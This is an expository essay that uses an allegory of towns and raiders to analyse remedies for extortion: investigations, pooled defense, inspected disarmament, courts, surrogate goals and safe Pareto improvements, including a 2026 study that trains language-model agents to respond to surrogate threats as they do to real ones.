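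Barron and Guo find two main remedies for extortion by workers who threaten to lie unless their manager pays them. The first is a public investigation. If it always reveals who worked, extortion disappears, but if it makes mistakes, some extortion remains and workers do less. Workers prefer a flawed investigation because it lets them collect some money they haven't earned. The second is a lasting relationship between the manager and each worker, in which refusing to pay an extortion demand can be rewarded later. Their result assumes that workers will carry out their threats to lie, though they also show that workers can be willing to do so without committing to it in advance. A league should therefore act only on evidence that other members can inspect, such as a burned field and tracks leading away from it.

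### Paying for a common defense

Suppose that each of twenty towns receives one threat a season and loses 17 on average, counting both payments and fires. A patrol that costs 60 a season would halve the number of threats. Each town would contribute 3 and save 8.5, so all of them should want the patrol.

But if protection grows in proportion to spending, a town's own contribution of 3 saves it only about 0.4. Its neighbors' contributions save it about 8 more whether or not it pays, and every town can reason the same way.

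A conditional pledge can solve part of the problem. If the patrol rides only when all twenty towns have signed, there is no patrol unless every town signs, and a town that signs contributes 3 to save 8.5. The last town to sign could then hold out for a payment from the other nineteen. Requiring only eighteen signatures takes that power away from any single town, but two towns can then benefit from the patrol without contributing. Shared grain stores avoid this free riding because the towns can refuse to feed anyone who didn't contribute.

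### Inspection and disarmament

Towns could also agree to give up the horsemen and torches. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies disarmament as a commitment not to take certain actions, which other players can check by watching the game. Checking this way works well when the first violation does little harm. But if a town learns of a violation only when its fields are burning, it is too late to prevent the damage, so the town needs inspectors who can find the horsemen beforehand.

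Disarmament makes cheating more profitable. If a town secretly keeps its horsemen while the others give theirs up, no victim can strike back. In the base case it then gains 7.5 per threat, compared with 3.5 when half of its burned victims strike back. By threatening each of the other nineteen towns once, it would gain about 142. If the penalty for hiding horsemen is 80, inspectors need a better than 64 percent chance of finding them before the first ride to deter cheating. If the penalty is 300, a 32 percent chance is enough, but someone must still be strong enough to enforce the penalty.

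The towns also lose horses they could have used for plowing, and inspectors learn where each town keeps its grain and where its wall is thin.

The choice of measures depends mainly on why conquest fails. If walls keep conquerors out, towns can give up their horsemen and keep their archers, who can defend a wall but can't reach a neighbor's barns. But if conquest fails only because victims would retaliate, as Jervis argued of the nuclear powers, giving up the means of destruction could make conquest worthwhile again.

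### Law and enforceable agreements

A court could forbid threats while still letting people bargain over what they have to offer. In the base case, the raider gains an average of 7.5 from a threat and the target loses 17, so most communities should welcome a ban. A community that receives as many threats as it makes loses an average of 9.5 for each threat it makes. But a community that receives fewer than about 44 threats for every 100 it makes does better without the ban. Support is therefore likely to be strongest before anyone knows who the raiders will be.

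The towns could try to buy the raiders' consent. Paying raiders between 7.5 and 17 for each threat they give up would leave both sides better off, but it would also give other people a reason to start raiding so that the towns would pay them to stop.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevents destructive threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. They don't give detailed reasons, but some are easy to think of. A community that accepted the law while weak may reject it after growing strong. The court must also be able to punish the strongest member, and whoever controls a force that large can make demands of everyone. A majority could also use the court to forbid things that only a minority values, a danger the essay mentions when discussing majority rule.

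A weak court may be worse than none if it also stops private revenge. Suppose towns used to avenge half of all fires, and a court then forbids revenge but punishes only a third of fires, as harshly as the towns did. Extortion then pays if at least 39 percent of targets yield, whereas before the threshold was 47 percent.

Better enforcement of private agreements might also help. Moorhouse and MacAskill think very advanced AI could make contracts "iron-clad," so that parties who don't trust each other could still trade. But the same technology could commit a raider to carrying out his threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that aggressive commitments, as well as cooperative ones, may become more credible when AI systems can read each other's decision procedures. Enforceable promises reduce extortion only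 if the rules exclude promises to do harm.

### Threatening something harmless

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes changing what the threatener targets. In his example, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She therefore adopts a *surrogate goal*: she makes herself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. A threatener can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

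Few people can change what they care about at will, but a town can instruct the steward who bargains for it. Suppose a raider's demand is refused and the raider burns five cartloads of his own hay. The town tells the steward to treat this as if the wheat had been lost, and cuts his wages by the same amount whether the hay is burned or the wheat is lost. The table leaves out the cost of the ride.

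| What happens | The town's real gain or loss | What the steward counts | The raider's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town pays | −15 | −15 | +15 |
| The town refuses and the raider leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The town refuses and he burns the wheat | −80 | −80 | −5 |
| The town refuses and he burns his hay | 0 | −80 | −5 |

The steward has the same reasons to pay or refuse whichever threat he faces, and the raider loses the same 5 by carrying out either. If all the towns adopt the measure and the raiders accept it, ten threats still bring in 90, but the fire that used to destroy 80 units of wheat now burns only hay. The measure helps most if executed threats are the main concern. It does not reduce payments or make threats less profitable.

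A good surrogate is hard to design. It must be something that rarely comes up outside threats, or the steward will waste effort preventing harmless hay fires. It must also be separate from what the town really values, so that a raider can't threaten both with one act. Baumann recommends a surrogate that can grow, such as an ever larger sphere, because a raider who wants to make a bigger threat might otherwise add the wheat to it. People who share a concern pose another problem. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on all of them, an advantage the threatener would lose by targeting unrelated surrogates.

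*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the first tests with AI systems. It uses 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user, for example by spending $100 on advertisements against the user's business. Each scenario also has a version with a surrogate threat, in which the threatener would burn the same amount of money instead. The researchers wanted the model to give in equally often to both. Simply instructing it to do so worked poorly. Extra training worked much better, and so did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other behavior. The extra training used GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026, and the experiments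 tested only how the target responds, not whether threateners would switch to surrogate threats.

### Why the threatener might not accept

In the table, the raider has no reason to prefer burning hay to burning wheat. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that he might therefore go on threatening the wheat. The town could make the hay threat slightly more attractive by asking him to burn only four cartloads. The Center on Long-Term Risk also considers this adjustment in its research agenda.

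This sweetener is weak when threats cost little to carry out. Even if carrying out a threat against the hay cost him nothing, he would save only 0.5 per threat on average. Suppose he suspects that stewards secretly care less about hay and would pay half the time instead of six times in ten. His average gain from threatening the hay would then fall from 7.5 to 5.9, or to 6.5 if the threat were free to carry out, so he would threaten the wheat instead. Even with the free hay threat, he switches to hay only if he expects the threat to work at least 57 percent of the time. Convincing him that the steward's instructions are real therefore matters much more than making hay threats cheaper to carry out.

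The town could instead resist threats to the wheat more firmly, but Baumann warns that if a target makes changes that hurt threateners, they may punish it for doing so, aiming at what it originally cared about. He suggests adopting a surrogate before taking any hostile measures, so that the surrogate can absorb this punishment too.

The raider also knows things that the town doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) considers drawbacks for the threatener that his target can't see, such as damage to his reputation or the reactions of third parties. One raider may want other towns to see smoke over the fields, while another may fear that burning wheat would bring the king's soldiers. A surrogate goal that works against the second raider may be useless against the first. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of uncertainty as one of two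 key obstacles.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each has a commission decide whether to send an army. If both send armies, they fight and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

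The countries can tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat two competing peaceful claims as if they were a war. The commissions then face the same choice with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions. But when those decisions would have led to war, they now lead to two leaders in a desert, and each country's actual payoff is 1. Neither country has to predict who would have backed down. Each must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise a country that kept its army could take everything.

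The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

Side payments make such improvements possible in more situations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, the darer gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which would give the first 8 and itself nothing. It would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But the two can bind themselves to a joint plan that uses this option. Where the first player would have dared and the second swerved, the second concedes and the first pays it 3, so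 they get 5 and 3. Other payments give them 3 and 5 where only the second would have dared, and 4 each where both would have swerved. Where both would have dared, they choose at random between both daring and both swerving, with the odds set so that each gets −2 on average. No outcome is worse for either player, and their reasons for daring or swerving stay the same. In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements much more common. But players who can bind themselves jointly have already solved much of the problem that makes extortion hard to prevent.

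Parties that have made incompatible demands can also limit the damage by renegotiating. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and colleagues study computer programs that bargain for their owners and renegotiate whenever their original choices would have led to a bad outcome for both. A raider and a town whose limits differ by 3 could agree in advance that such a deadlock will end with burned hay.

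The Center on Long-Term Risk sees three reasons why a party might still refuse the arrangement. The other side might demand more because conflict has become less harmful, much as people with insurance may take less care. It might also demand more without joining the arrangement. Or each side might insist on a different improvement, giving them something new to fight over. A town can guard against the first danger by joining only if the raider's demand stays at 15, but it may not know what he would have demanded without the arrangement.

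As precedents for the idea, the center mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and *counting coup*, a Plains Indian practice in which a warrior won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

### An order for choosing

Where conquest already fails, it makes sense to start with measures that a community can take alone and that frighten nobody, and to leave until later those that others could turn into new threats.

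1. Find out why conquest fails. If the reason is walls or distance, all the measures are open. If it is fear of retaliation, rule out any disarmament that would remove that fear.
2. Decide how much burned wheat matters compared with lost grain, since this determines how much a surrogate goal is worth.
3. List what an attacker could ruin cheaply and protect the worst cases first, like the dam above the lower fields. Check that spreading things out doesn't make them easier to seize.
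4. If a surrogate goal seems workable, adopt it before announcing any policy of refusal or revenge. Drop it if threateners ignore it or raise their demands.
5. Work out what share of targets must refuse to make threats unprofitable, and seek pledges from at least that many. A ban on payments helps only if few people evade it.
6. If too few will refuse, raise the threatener's losses, with boycotts before force. Set the standard of evidence before the first accusation.
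7. Negotiate inspections while everyone is still armed, and give up weapons only as fast as the inspectors prove that they can find hidden ones.
8. Set up a court before it is clear who would gain from threats, and let towns keep their own means of punishment until the court has enforced a ruling against a strong member.
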